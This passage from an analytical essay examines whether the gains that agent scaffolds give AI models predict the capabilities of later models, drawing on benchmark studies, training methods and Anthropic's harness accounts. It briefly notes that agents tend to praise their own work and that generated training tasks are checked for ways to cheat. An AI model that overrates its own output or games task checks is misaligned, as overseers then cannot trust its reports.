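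Most people who use Claude Code and Codex check the work as it proceeds, but METR tested both scaffolds without a user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no one was there to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed its four-step plan to the end, judged its solution to be poor, and submitted it anyway. A human user could have corrected both mistakes, so the test may miss part of what these scaffolds contribute in ordinary use.

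*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical LessWrong post, argues that much of the improvement in practical programming between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, not from better models. Its main example is the release of Opus 4.5 alongside a major Claude Code update, but because both changed at once, the example can't show which one caused the improvement. METR's test kept the model fixed and found no clear advantage for the product scaffold, though it covered only tasks without a user.

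Later studies of programming agents also found small differences between scaffolds. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line work. For a given model, the success rates of any two scaffolds differed by at most 8 percentage points, or four tasks, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. Tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. All three scaffolds were full agent systems, so the study doesn't show how much they add to a minimal loop.

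Two other studies did include a minimal loop, mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model little more than a command line. *What Does a Harness Buy?* tested seven models, including the newer Claude Opus 5.5, in three scaffolds. On a set of hard tasks, each scaffold came first with two models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for first with the seventh. On a larger set, any two scaffolds differed by about 2 points or less on average. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that fuller scaffolds sometimes lowered scores. It ran four models through 58 chains of requests, each chain on a single code project, in mini-SWE-agent and three fuller scaffolds. The fuller scaffold scored clearly lower than mini-SWE-agent in five of the 12 comparisons and never scored clearly higher.

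The gaps in these results are much smaller than the nearly 30 points between a simple scaffold and the best public one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that the gap on programming tasks has shrunk since 2024. But the older figure compares one simple scaffold with the best of many public entries, while the newer studies each compare a few scaffolds chosen in advance, so part of the apparent decline comes from the difference in method.

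### Starace's experiment on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) found much larger gaps on research questions than these programming studies did. It compared three scaffolds across five models, with the predictions and methods published in advance. The test used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from Level 2, the two easier of GAIA's three levels, with three attempts at each question. The first scaffold was a standard ReAct loop. In the second, Planner-Actor-Rater, a planner divides the task into steps, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater accepts the answer or asks for more work. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without using tools and then follows it from a fresh prompt.

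Starace predicted that the most capable models would depend less on their scaffold. On Level 1, the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank as the Anthropic models got larger, from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On Level 2, the gaps for the same models were 26, 22 and 28 points. Starace rejected the prediction because the most capable of the three had the largest gap on Level 2. The table gives the Level 2 scores in percent, excluding runs that failed because of a software fault.

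| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Best gain over ReAct | Difference between the two planning scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 19.3 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.6 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

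The size of the gap for Opus 4.7 depends on how failed runs are counted. Anthropic's interface had begun to return an error code that its own software library could not read, which ended 314 runs, all in the two planning scaffolds. Counting these runs as wrong answers lowers the model's best score from 84% to 70% and its gap from 28 points to 14. That is too harsh, because the model would have answered some of those questions correctly. Leaving the runs out is probably too generous, because the error arose after the software had removed earlier web addresses from a long record of work. Long runs often involve hard questions, so excluding them raises the score. The true gap probably lies between 14 and 28 points.

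The scaffolds also differed in their tools. ReAct had a web browser and no text editor, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so comparisons with ReAct measure the combined effect of tools and scaffold structure. Only the two planning scaffolds had identical tools. Opus 4.7's scores on those two differed by 1.3 points and Haiku 4.5's by 26, and the difference is still much larger for Haiku 4.5 when failed runs count as wrong. This fairer comparison fits the original prediction better than the headline result does, at least for Anthropic's models. But it includes no minimal scaffold, and part of the difference for Haiku 4.5 arises because it scored lower with planner-then-executor than with ReAct.

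Starace had planned to turn on the models' reasoning mode but left it off because of the cost. Reasoning does much of what a separate planner and rater do, so the plain loop might have scored closer to the others with it on. The gains of 6 to 28 points therefore apply to models in a weaker setting than people would normally use for hard tasks.

Differences between the two studies help explain why Starace found a large gap and METR found none. METR gave its agents software tasks, had worked on its own scaffolds for years, and tested GPT-5, which reasons before it acts. Starace's agents had to find facts on the web, where the choice of search tool can determine whether they reach an answer at all, and their ReAct loop was an unmodified default. METR's result doesn't prove that the gap is zero, because its time-horizon estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference.

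### Apparent trends with model strength

The gap can seem to shrink because scores cannot exceed 100%. Opus 4.7 scored 83% on Level 1 in the ReAct loop, which left little room for a better scaffold to help. Starace suggests this as one possible explanation for the different results on the two levels. This ceiling cannot explain all the variation between models. On the logit scale, which stretches differences near the top, the best scaffold raised the Level 2 score by 1.4 for Opus 4.7 but only 0.4 for GPT-5.5.

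*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* shows how measurement problems can make the gap between scaffolds appear to grow or shrink as models get larger. It tested five scaffolds on 18 tasks with four small models, the largest with 4.7 billion weights. One scaffold required a reply format that none of the models could reliably produce. It stayed near the bottom while the other scaffolds improved with larger models, so the gap between best and worst appeared to grow. Two other scaffolds reached perfect scores on eight tasks with the largest model, which made the gap between them appear to shrink. A model from a different family created an apparent peak in the middle of the size range. The study concludes that four models are too few to establish how the gap changes with model size.

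Whether the gap shrinks may also depend on the type of work. *Beyond the Model* compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a full product, on ten Qwen and DeepSeek models. According to *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, OpenCode's advantage shrank with stronger models on bug repair but grew on open-ended work with a whole code project. A plausible reason is that strong models can manage short repairs without extra tools but are the only ones that can use those tools well on long jobs. The models ran without reasoning, so the trend may not apply to reasoning models.

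### Equal scores, different problems

Two scaffolds with the same score may let a model solve different problems. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading open-source scaffolds, all using GPT-4o, on the 300 problems of SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 147 problems in the best scaffold, 184 in at least one of the five, and only 52 in all five. The best scaffold therefore missed 37 problems that the model solved in another. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) found a similar pattern with a newer Qwen model, which solved nearly the same number of problems in each of two scaffolds, but substantially different ones.

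Hao and colleagues conclude that scaffolds steer a model toward different solutions by changing what it inspects and checks. But some of the 37 problems are probably due to luck. Even in a single scaffold, a model that solves a problem in 30% of its attempts has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. No one could have scored the total of 184 either, since that would require knowing in advance which scaffold to use for each problem. That total is better evidence that the model had untapped ability than of how large the gap was.

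A forecast may correctly predict the next model's score but be wrong about which problems it can solve. If the next model solved 147 problems in a minimal scaffold, they might not be the same 147 that the current model solved in its best scaffold. A product manager may care only about the total, but someone worried about one dangerous capability needs to know whether the next model can do that particular task.

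Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how far two scaffolds agree on which models are better. With enough tasks, their measure is approximately

agreement = V_model / (V_model + V_fit)

Here V_model is the variation from lasting differences between models, and V_fit is the variation from how well particular models suit particular scaffolds. Estimates of the formula's value ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 across benchmarks. A value of 0.15 means the variation from fit is almost six times as large as the variation from the models themselves. Adding more tasks does not remove the variation from fit. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) also found that the best scaffold for a model depended on the task. It covered 66 combinations of model and scaffold, but with only one run per task and unequal budgets.

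*HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models can improve scaffolds, found that improvements developed with one model only partly carried over to others. This is further evidence that part of a scaffold's gain can depend on how well it fits a particular model, although the evidence comes from moving scaffolds between models rather than removing them.

### A small model that beat a larger one

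A scaffold can add far more than the recent programming studies suggest. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used four benchmarks that ask what the characters in a story believe or want. One model, the builder, wrote a scaffold for another. The builder could practice on 195 questions with known answers, and the study then tested the finished scaffold on 3,900 questions. GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.8% with a plain prompt, averaged 76.3% across 57 scaffolds from various builders, and reached 91.2% with the best one. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a scaffold.

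GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4 are a small and a large model of the same generation, so when the smaller one overtook the larger, it showed that a good scaffold can make up for a difference in size. It did not show that a scaffold can forecast the next generation. Testing that would require giving a plain prompt to GPT-5.4-mini's successor and seeing whether it came close to 91.2%. If GPT-5.4 stood in for that successor, the carry-over ratio would be only 13.1/42.4, or 0.31, meaning that even the much larger model gained less than a third of what the best scaffold had added.

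The best scaffold also came from GPT-5.5, a later model than the target, so a forecaster who had only GPT-5.4-mini could not have used it. When GPT-5.4-mini built its own scaffolds, it averaged 68.1%, which still beats plain GPT-5.4 but gives a much lower forecast.

Much of the improvement came from ordinary code rather than from the target model. The builders wrote code that recognized regular patterns in the questions and worked out the answers. In the 91.2% run, code and fixed rules answered 86% of the questions. In another run they answered every question and scored 87.9%, so that score doesn't measure GPT-5.4-mini's ability. Such a scaffold contains the builder's understanding of the benchmark, and there is no particular reason to expect the target's successor to acquire that understanding on the same schedule.

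The study also supports the idea that stronger models gain less. Five builders wrote scaffolds for both GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, gained 26.2 points on average, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, which started at 76.1%, gained 11.0. The gain on each benchmark had a correlation of 0.75 with how far below 100% the model had started. On benchmarks where Gemini 3.5 Flash was already good, the scaffold often lowered its score. With only two target models, from different developers, the study cannot separate the effect of a stronger model from the effect of having less room to improve.

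### Why the best of many scaffolds looks too good

The best available scaffold is usually the one with the highest published score, and that score partly reflects luck. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two scaffolds. With the model and scaffold unchanged, the score from a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at the least random sampling setting.

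Suppose that k scaffolds are equally good, with a true score of p, and that each measured score has a random error with standard deviation σ. The expected score of the winner is then

p + σ × m(k)

where m(k) is the average maximum of k random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.16 for five scaffolds and 1.87 for 20. The table shows how many points the winner gains by luck alone, using a standard deviation of 1.5 points for 500 tasks. For 50 similar tasks the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points, because random error grows as the number of tasks falls.

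| Scaffolds compared | 500 tasks | 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 11.9 |

With 50 tasks, the best and worst of three equally good scaffolds would differ by about 8 points on average. That is as large as the biggest difference in Vats and Golev's study, although the random error on their tasks may have been smaller. The figures in the table are close to a worst case because they assume that all the scaffolds are equally good. If one scaffold is much better than the others, it will usually score highest without much luck.

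Picking the best of many scaffolds makes the forecast too high, because luck raises the best scaffolded score but not the minimal one. If a scaffold truly adds 10 points and the next model gains 10 points in a minimal scaffold, the carry-over ratio should be 1. But if luck among 20 scaffolds adds 2.8 points to the winner's score on a 500-task benchmark, the measured ratio is 10/12.8, or 0.78. On 50 tasks it would be 0.53. A forecaster would wrongly conclude that the next model gained less than the scaffold added.

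Developers can also tune a scaffold to the same questions on which they report its score, and rerunning it on those questions would not correct for this. They can avoid the problem by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and measuring it on another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes selecting and adjusting a scaffold on a small development set, then running the agent six times on each task in a larger test set. In the experiment by Qian and colleagues, the best scores in practice exceeded the final scores by 2.1 points on average, and by 4.8 points for scaffolds that GPT-5.5 had built. Their figure of 91.2% is itself the highest of 57 final scores, and the average for GPT-5.5's scaffolds was 87.5%.

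### What a changing gap does to the forecast

A shrinking gap can make the forecast look accurate for a while even if scaffolds have no real connection to later models. Suppose each new model scores 10 points higher than the last in a minimal scaffold. When the best scaffold adds 30 points, the forecast for the next model is 20 points too high and the carry-over ratio is 0.33. When the gap has fallen to 10 points, the forecast is exactly right, but only by coincidence. When the gap reaches 2 points, the forecast is 8 points too low and the ratio is 5.

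The gap may close because the new model has caught up with the old scaffolded score, or because the old scaffold has stopped helping, so a closed gap does not by itself confirm the forecast. Reports that scaffolds no longer help can support the forecast only if they also give the older model's scores.

If the gap persisted, the forecast would still predict some improvement, but it could be inaccurate. A scaffold could add 20 points to every generation while each new model gained only 5 in a minimal scaffold. On programming tasks, the gap in recent studies is often too small to forecast anything. GAIA's Level 2 still left room to test the forecast in 2026, but that would require running the successors of Starace's five models in the same ReAct loop, with the same tools and the same reasoning setting (on or off) for both generations.

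## How a scaffold's work can pass into the next model

A scaffold does not change a model's weights, so its gains do not automatically carry over to the next model. The forecast is more credible if developers use scaffolds to train that model. They can fine-tune it on runs that an older model completed in a scaffold, apply reinforcement learning while it works inside a scaffold, or use scaffolds to find weaknesses and train against them. But scaffold builders and model developers often work on the same tasks, and each group could make progress without affecting the other.

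### Training on successful runs

In the most direct route, a developer runs a model in a strong scaffold on many tasks, checks the results, fine-tunes a model on the successful runs, and repeats the process with the improved model. Suppose a scaffold has a model write tests before it changes any code, and this raises its success rate from 30% to 50%. The successful runs then contain many examples of writing tests first, and a model trained on them may write tests first without the scaffold's prompt.

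The cycle needs a reliable check. *HarnessPAI* (2026), which applies the method to robotics, keeps only the runs that meet the task's own condition for success. *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026) uses an image generator to show how the cycle repeats. The trained generator averaged 82.3 on four benchmarks without the scaffold's written skills, half a point more than the old generator averaged with them. Adding a new set of skills then raised the average again.

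Training doesn't always recover the whole gain. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tested this on competition mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. Their scaffold had the model write many separate solutions and then combine them in groups until one remained. They kept the runs with a correct final answer, joined each into one long text, and fine-tuned the same model to write such a text in a single call. The original model solved about 31% of the test problems alone and 43.6% with 85 calls in the scaffold. The fine-tuned model leveled off near 36%, a carry-over ratio of about 0.4. When they fine-tuned a model with more than twice as many weights, it scored higher than the original model did with the scaffold.

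Gai and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the shortfall. Their example is a network of N points joined by one-way links, where the task is to decide whether any route leads from point s to point t. A model that can only look up whether one point links to another can't do this in a single step, but a scaffold can do it over many steps by keeping a list of the points it has reached and asking the model about their links, which takes at most N² questions. A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much step-by-step work it can do in one pass. Gai and colleagues prove that no model of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve every case of the route problem, even if it writes out reasoning whose length grows with the logarithm of the input size. The proof assumes that NL ⊄ TC⁰, a widely believed conjecture that circuits of fixed depth cannot solve all problems of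 this kind.

Longer reasoning can remove the obstacle. In another of their experiments, a small model had to simplify arithmetic expressions with 20 operations. It scored far lower than it did in a scaffold when trained to write out only a few of the steps, but matched the scaffolded score when trained to write out 19 or 20. The next model in a developer's line is often larger or reasons for longer, so scaffolded performance could still forecast its capability even if models of the same size face a limit. But when the next model is larger, the cause of its improvement is harder to identify, because it might have improved as much without any scaffolded runs.

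Some runs are also too long to train on. Gai and colleagues found that small versions of their scaffold gave no clear gain with QED-Nano, a model built for mathematical proofs. A larger version helped, but its runs were more than five times the length they considered feasible for training.

In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) got much better results by translating the scaffold's work into actions that a minimal scaffold could carry out. During training runs, Qwen3.5-9B, another small model, worked in a minimal scaffold with one command-line tool. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used guidance from a specialist scaffold to review each action before it ran and replace poor ones. Ye and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model on the corrected runs and tested it without the reviewer or the specialist scaffold. The table gives success rates in percent and the carry-over ratio calculated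 from them.

| Tasks | Original, minimal scaffold | Original, specialist scaffold | Trained, minimal scaffold | Carry-over ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 31.0 | 39.0 | 44.0 | 1.6 |
| Everyday apps | 26.8 | 48.2 | 58.9 | 1.5 |
| Chemical synthesis | 12.0 | 38.0 | 30.0 | 0.7 |
| Average | 23.3 | 41.7 | 44.3 | 1.1 |

The reviewer was a stronger model, but that alone doesn't explain the gain. On the chemistry tasks, training on its reviews without the scaffold's guidance left the small model at 11%. When the reviewer had the correct answers instead of that guidance, the small model reached only 15%. These results come from training a separate model for each type of task, but a general-purpose successor has to learn many types at once. When Ye and colleagues trained one model on all three types, it averaged 35.8%, and the ratio fell to 0.7.

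Simply copying scaffolded runs did not improve the small model on the chemistry tasks. Fine-tuning it on its own runs in the specialist scaffold left it at 12%, and fine-tuning it on GPT-5.6 Sol's runs there reduced it to 3%. The model trained on Sol's runs kept trying to use tools that the minimal scaffold didn't have. This comparison does not test the full cycle, because Ye and colleagues included unsuccessful runs. But *CoTrace* (2026) also found that gains from training with one scaffold largely disappeared in another. On SWE-bench Lite, its original model solved 34.7% of the problems in a minimal scaffold, while its fine-tuned model solved 24.7%. The fine-tuned model solved 35.0% with a scaffold adapted to it. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites losses of up to 29 points when fine-tuned models moved to a different scaffold.

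The worst outcome for the forecast is that the successor learns the old scaffold's conventions and performs well only with that scaffold. Its scaffolded score would then rise while its minimal-scaffold score stayed the same or fell.

### Reinforcement learning inside a scaffold

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the actions in the better ones more likely. Training relies on the contrast between success and failure, so the model learns very little from a task it always fails. A scaffold can help it succeed on some attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a group of eight will include at least one success only about 8% of the time. If a scaffold raises that chance to 20%, the group will include at least one about 83% of the time.

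*SkillScaffold* (2026) uses a scaffold in this way, adding written advice to some attempts during training. On tasks where every attempt without advice had failed, the advice raised the success rate by 21 points, compared with 5 points on tasks where some had succeeded. To see whether the model retained the advice, the study picked training tasks where the advice had helped early on, then tested later versions of the model on them without it. The success rate without advice rose by 17 to 65 points on four benchmarks, although the increase on one was uncertain. The model had kept training, so it might have improved on some of these tasks anyway.

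DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has used this kind of training on a large scale. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), it trained the model of that name in a minimal scaffold with only a command line, in several versions of Claude Code, and in a mixture of other scaffolds. Scores on programming benchmarks rose with more training in each setting. DeepSeek also merged the weights from different runs so that the next round could start from a model that combined their improvements. Claude Code is Anthropic's product, so a scaffold built for one company's models can contribute to another company's next model.

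Reinforcement learning can also make a model dependent on its scaffold. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model trained in only one scaffold may come to rely on details such as the order in which it receives its work history. It proposes training in several scaffolds that differ in relevant ways. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) observed a similar effect on small web tasks, where training made the model's preferred actions specific to the scaffold. When a new interface let the model make several clicks at once, its score fell at first, even though the interface allowed slightly better results. After more training, the model did better than it had with the old interface. A scaffold that looks useless with today's model may therefore help a model trained with it.

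### Training against known weaknesses

A developer can learn from scaffolds without training on their runs. Scaffolds let people try a model on long, realistic jobs, and the failures show what the developer needs to train the next model to do.

DeepSeek asks employees and outside partners to use its latest model in their ordinary work and report failures. It then builds imitation versions of the software, recreates the conditions of the failure, and trains the model on the resulting tasks. For programming, it selects sessions that were very complex or went badly and has several agents turn them into new exercises. One agent designs the task, another sets up the software and tests, several more try to solve it, and an inspector looks for mistakes and ways to cheat. The old model doesn't need to have succeeded at the original work, even with a scaffold, for this process to produce training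 tasks.

A scaffold that partly corrects a weakness may draw attention to it, but the developer then has to choose to work on that weakness and find a way to train it out. This makes the link between the scaffolded score and the next model's score less direct, and the resulting improvement may be larger or smaller than what the scaffold added.

### The common-cause explanation

Scaffolded scores could rise before minimal-scaffold scores even if the scaffolds did nothing to cause the later rise. A popular benchmark attracts both scaffold builders, who can improve their software in days, and model developers, who need months to train and release a model. Scaffolded scores would then rise first simply because scaffolds are quicker to build.

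These explanations predict different results if a developer keeps scaffolded runs out of training, meaning runs that used more than the minimal scaffold every agent needs. If the gain comes from training on these runs, the next model's minimal-scaffold score should rise less without them, especially on problems that the old model solved only with help. If the gain comes mainly from training against known weaknesses, leaving the runs out should matter little as long as the developer still knows what went wrong. If a common cause explains both the scaffold's gain and the next model's, the score should rise as much as it would have with the runs. In that case, the forecast should also fail on tasks that interest scaffold builders but not model developers.

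Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026) ran a small version of this test in *Training with Harnesses*, where they trained Qwen3-8B to classify legal cases and chemical reactions. Their scaffold searched a store of labeled cases for similar ones, had the model draft an answer, and then showed it cases that supported or contradicted the draft. They trained one version of the model to match the answers it gave when it could see the scaffold's final prompt, and another with ordinary reinforcement learning and no scaffold.

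| Model | Legal charges (F1 score) | Chemical reactions (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no scaffold | 55.3 | 30.1 |
| Original, in the scaffold | 60.2 | 79.0 |
| Trained without the scaffold | 62.4 | 90.0 |
| Trained with the scaffold, then tested without it | 69.5 | 90.8 |
| Trained with the scaffold and tested in it | 68.4 | 83.6 |

On chemical reactions, the carry-over ratio is 1.24 for the model trained with the scaffold and 1.22 for the one trained without it. Ordinary training on the same kind of task did about as well, so a high final score alone doesn't show that the scaffold's work passed into the model. On legal charges, training with the scaffold added another 7 points, which suggests that the scaffold contributed directly. Both versions were trained on thousands of examples of the task being tested, so the experiment shows what can happen when a developer concentrates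 on a benchmark, but not how often it happens in a general-purpose model.

In another controlled comparison, *PATS* (2026) trained two copies of a small model on simulated household tasks, one with written advice and one without. Without the advice at test time, the copy that had trained with it assigned a higher probability to the actions in 24 successful runs than the other copy did. Those runs came from the original model working with the same advice, so the test favored the copy that had trained with it. The test also measured how closely the copies matched those runs, not how many tasks they completed.

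Nobody has published such a comparison for two otherwise identical leading models. DeepSeek's scores improved in a command-line scaffold, which shows that scores can rise without training in an elaborate scaffold, but the company also used elaborate scaffolds elsewhere in training. METR found that OpenAI's post-training improved GPT-4 more than METR's scaffold did, which is compatible with all of these explanations.

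### Which gains a model can take over

Some of what scaffolds provide is easier to train into a model than the rest. Many gains come from repairing a model's memory or its connection to its tools. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) fixed mismatches between what models tried to do and what their tools did. With those fixes, a simple ReAct loop matched or exceeded developers' reported scores in 61 of 66 cases. A later model can learn a tool's format or keep better notes, but it can't repair faulty software around it. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, for example, the OpenCode scaffold did not let a model continue an answer that had reached the length limit. With one Qwen model, 34 runs ended this way, and 33 of them failed. A better model might avoid the limit by writing shorter answers, but changing the scaffold would be more reliable.

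Memory depends on both the model and the scaffold. Many scaffolds use compaction, in which the model writes a summary to replace a long record of work. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares three models with the same compaction set-up on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of how much compaction it could use, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The later models were better at choosing what to keep, but they still needed software to store the summary and return it to them. The same is true of retained reasoning on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games.

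Anthropic also reports a gain from giving the model more control over its tools. Normally, everything a tool returns goes into the model's context, the text it can process at one time. When Opus 4.6 was allowed to write code to filter these results first, its BrowseComp score rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. The model wrote the filtering code, but it needed a scaffold that could run it. Both scores belong to the same model, so the gain came from the scaffold and is not evidence of progress between generations. It also shows that a few general tools can be more useful than a fixed procedure. A minimal scaffold with a command line may already allow the same filtering.

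A later model can supply some of a scaffold's extra inference compute itself by reasoning for longer. When DeepSeek raised its model's reasoning effort from 25 to 100 on a 100-point scale, the score on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, rose from 66.0% to 74.2% in a minimal scaffold. The longer reasoning still costs money, since the model produced about 2.5 times as many tokens. A model working alone also can't do everything that several can do at once. On ProgramBench, which asks agents to rebuild whole programs, DeepSeek's model reached the required standard in 30% of attempts when it worked in a team of agents for up to eight hours, compared with 20% alone. DeepSeek had trained the model to work in such teams, so in this case training inside a scaffold made the scaffold more worth keeping.

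Task-specific instructions pass into a model fairly well if they describe a procedure. Ye and colleagues identified 28 habits that their original model showed only in the specialist scaffold, such as inspecting a spreadsheet before editing it. The trained model showed these habits in 82% of the relevant cases on average. The rate was 100% for checking chemical structures with a standard program, but only 40% for reading every page of a long list of results. Chemistry was the area where the trained model stayed below the scaffolded score, and Ye and colleagues suggest that the scaffold's knowledge of reactions was harder to teach than its procedures. A developer can only train on instructions it knows, which rules out most companies' private rules.

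Outside information is the hardest part of a scaffold's work for the next model to replace. A model can memorize stable facts, as Zhao and colleagues' model did when it no longer needed the store of labeled reactions, but it needs tools to look up today's share prices or check whether a program it has just written will run. A command line and internet access can provide both, so whether the next model closes this part of the gap depends on whether those tools count as part of a minimal scaffold.

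### Anthropic's application-building scaffold

An Anthropic engineer describes how a scaffold for building complete applications without human help changed over three model generations. An early version used Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish too soon when it believed it was near the end of its context. The engineer calls this "context anxiety". Compaction did not fix it, so the scaffold used context resets, which cleared the context and started a new agent with written notes on the work so far. The problem largely disappeared with Opus 4.5, so the engineer dropped the resets and let the model work in one continuous session with compaction.

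The scaffold for Opus 4.5 had three agents. A planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator then built the application in sprints, adding one feature at a time. Before each sprint, the generator and an evaluator agreed on a list of requirements. The evaluator later clicked through the running application and sent the work back if it didn't meet them. In one test, the engineer asked for a program for making simple video games. The program that Opus 4.5 built alone looked roughly right at first, but its layout wasted space and its games didn't respond to the controls. When Opus 4.5 used the scaffold, the engineer could play the game, though some faults remained and the run cost more than 20 times as much.

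The engineer first tried to simplify this scaffold drastically but couldn't reproduce its results, so they began removing one part at a time. Opus 4.6 came out during this work, and the engineer dropped the sprints. The new model worked for over two hours without them to build a music production program in the browser. The engineer kept the planner because without it the generator started work too early and built applications with fewer features. They also kept the evaluator, but moved its checks from after every sprint to the end of the work. The evaluator was unnecessary for jobs that Opus 4.6 could do reliably without it, but it still helped with harder ones. In the music program, it found that the record button did nothing and that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline.

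The removed parts were aids to memory and concentration, which a better model could reasonably supply itself. The evaluator instead gave the generator test results from the running application and a second opinion. The engineer had found that agents tend to praise their own work, and that making a separate evaluator stricter was easier than making the generator more critical of itself. The planner is a less obvious case. Opus 4.6 could write a specification, since it did so as the planner, but it didn't write one first unless the scaffold made it. Developers could probably train a later model to write the specification first.

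This is one team's engineering account, not a controlled trial. The engineer personally judged a few applications, and the account gives no success rates for each model with and without each part of the scaffold. Sprints may already have been unnecessary with Opus 4.5. Anthropic retells the story of the resets in *Agent Harness Design* and *Scaling Managed Agents*, which both call them "dead weight", but neither adds separate evidence. None of the three accounts explains what changed in training. The case supports the absorption claim for two parts of a scaffold. It provides little evidence about the next-model claim, which would require Opus 4.6 alone to do as well as Opus 4.5 with the full scaffold.

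### Whether models depend on their makers' scaffolds

If developers train models in their own products, the models may do best in those products. Sayash Kapoor, who works on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, describes a possible example in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The leaderboard's team had tested models in its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, until Nicholas Carlini pointed out that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code.

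| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | Almost 10 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The team also found grading errors. After it accepted eight answers that the automatic grader had wrongly rejected and removed one impossible task, Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code rose from 78% to 95%. The scores in the table predate these corrections.

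Kapoor suggests two explanations for the gap. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and held back stronger ones. But Sonnet 4 also did much better in Claude Code, so tuning that began with the 4.5 models can't be the whole explanation. A fixed scaffold can suit one generation of models better than the next. From Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, the score fell by 9 points in CORE-Agent but rose by more than 35 in Claude Code.

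More recent results depend less on the scaffold. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of 45 hard programming problems in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On a larger, easier set, Claude Code led by about 2 points, but the lead was not statistically significant. DeepSeek tested its own model in eight configurations of six scaffolds, with the same weights and tasks. The table gives the results in percent for DeepSWE and the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

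| Scaffold | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 74.2 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek Harness, minimal | 72.6 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek Harness, standard | 70.5 | 85.8 |
| Claude Code | 69.8 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek Harness, tools called through code | 67.6 | 85.8 |
| Pi | 66.2 | 86.1 |
| Codex | 65.6 | 84.1 |
| OpenCode | 65.5 | 85.0 |

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* concludes that the model's abilities transfer well between scaffolds. The model doesn't need DeepSeek's own scaffold to do well, since an outside scaffold came first on DeepSWE and Claude Code beat two of DeepSeek's three configurations on Terminal-Bench. But DeepSeek had used Claude Code, OpenCode, Pi and all three versions of its own scaffold in training, so most of the tests used scaffolds familiar to the model. Of the other two, mini-SWE-agent closely resembles the minimal version of DeepSeek's scaffold, because both give the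 model only a command line. Codex was the one clearly unfamiliar scaffold, and it came last on Terminal-Bench and nearly last on DeepSWE. Its scores were still within a point of OpenCode's, which suggests that unfamiliarity had little effect on the model's performance.

A model can also become dependent on a minimal scaffold. *Finding the Right Fit* cites research in which agents trained in a minimal scaffold got much worse when their tools changed. If developers train models in the same kind of command-line loop that evaluators use, minimal-scaffold scores will rise partly through familiarity, and the carry-over ratio will rise with them. Other scaffolds would then add less to the minimal-scaffold score, leaving a smaller gain to use as a forecast. DeepSeek's model did best on both benchmarks in a minimal scaffold, so these results would forecast no improvement for its successor.

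## The record and the forecasts in software engineering

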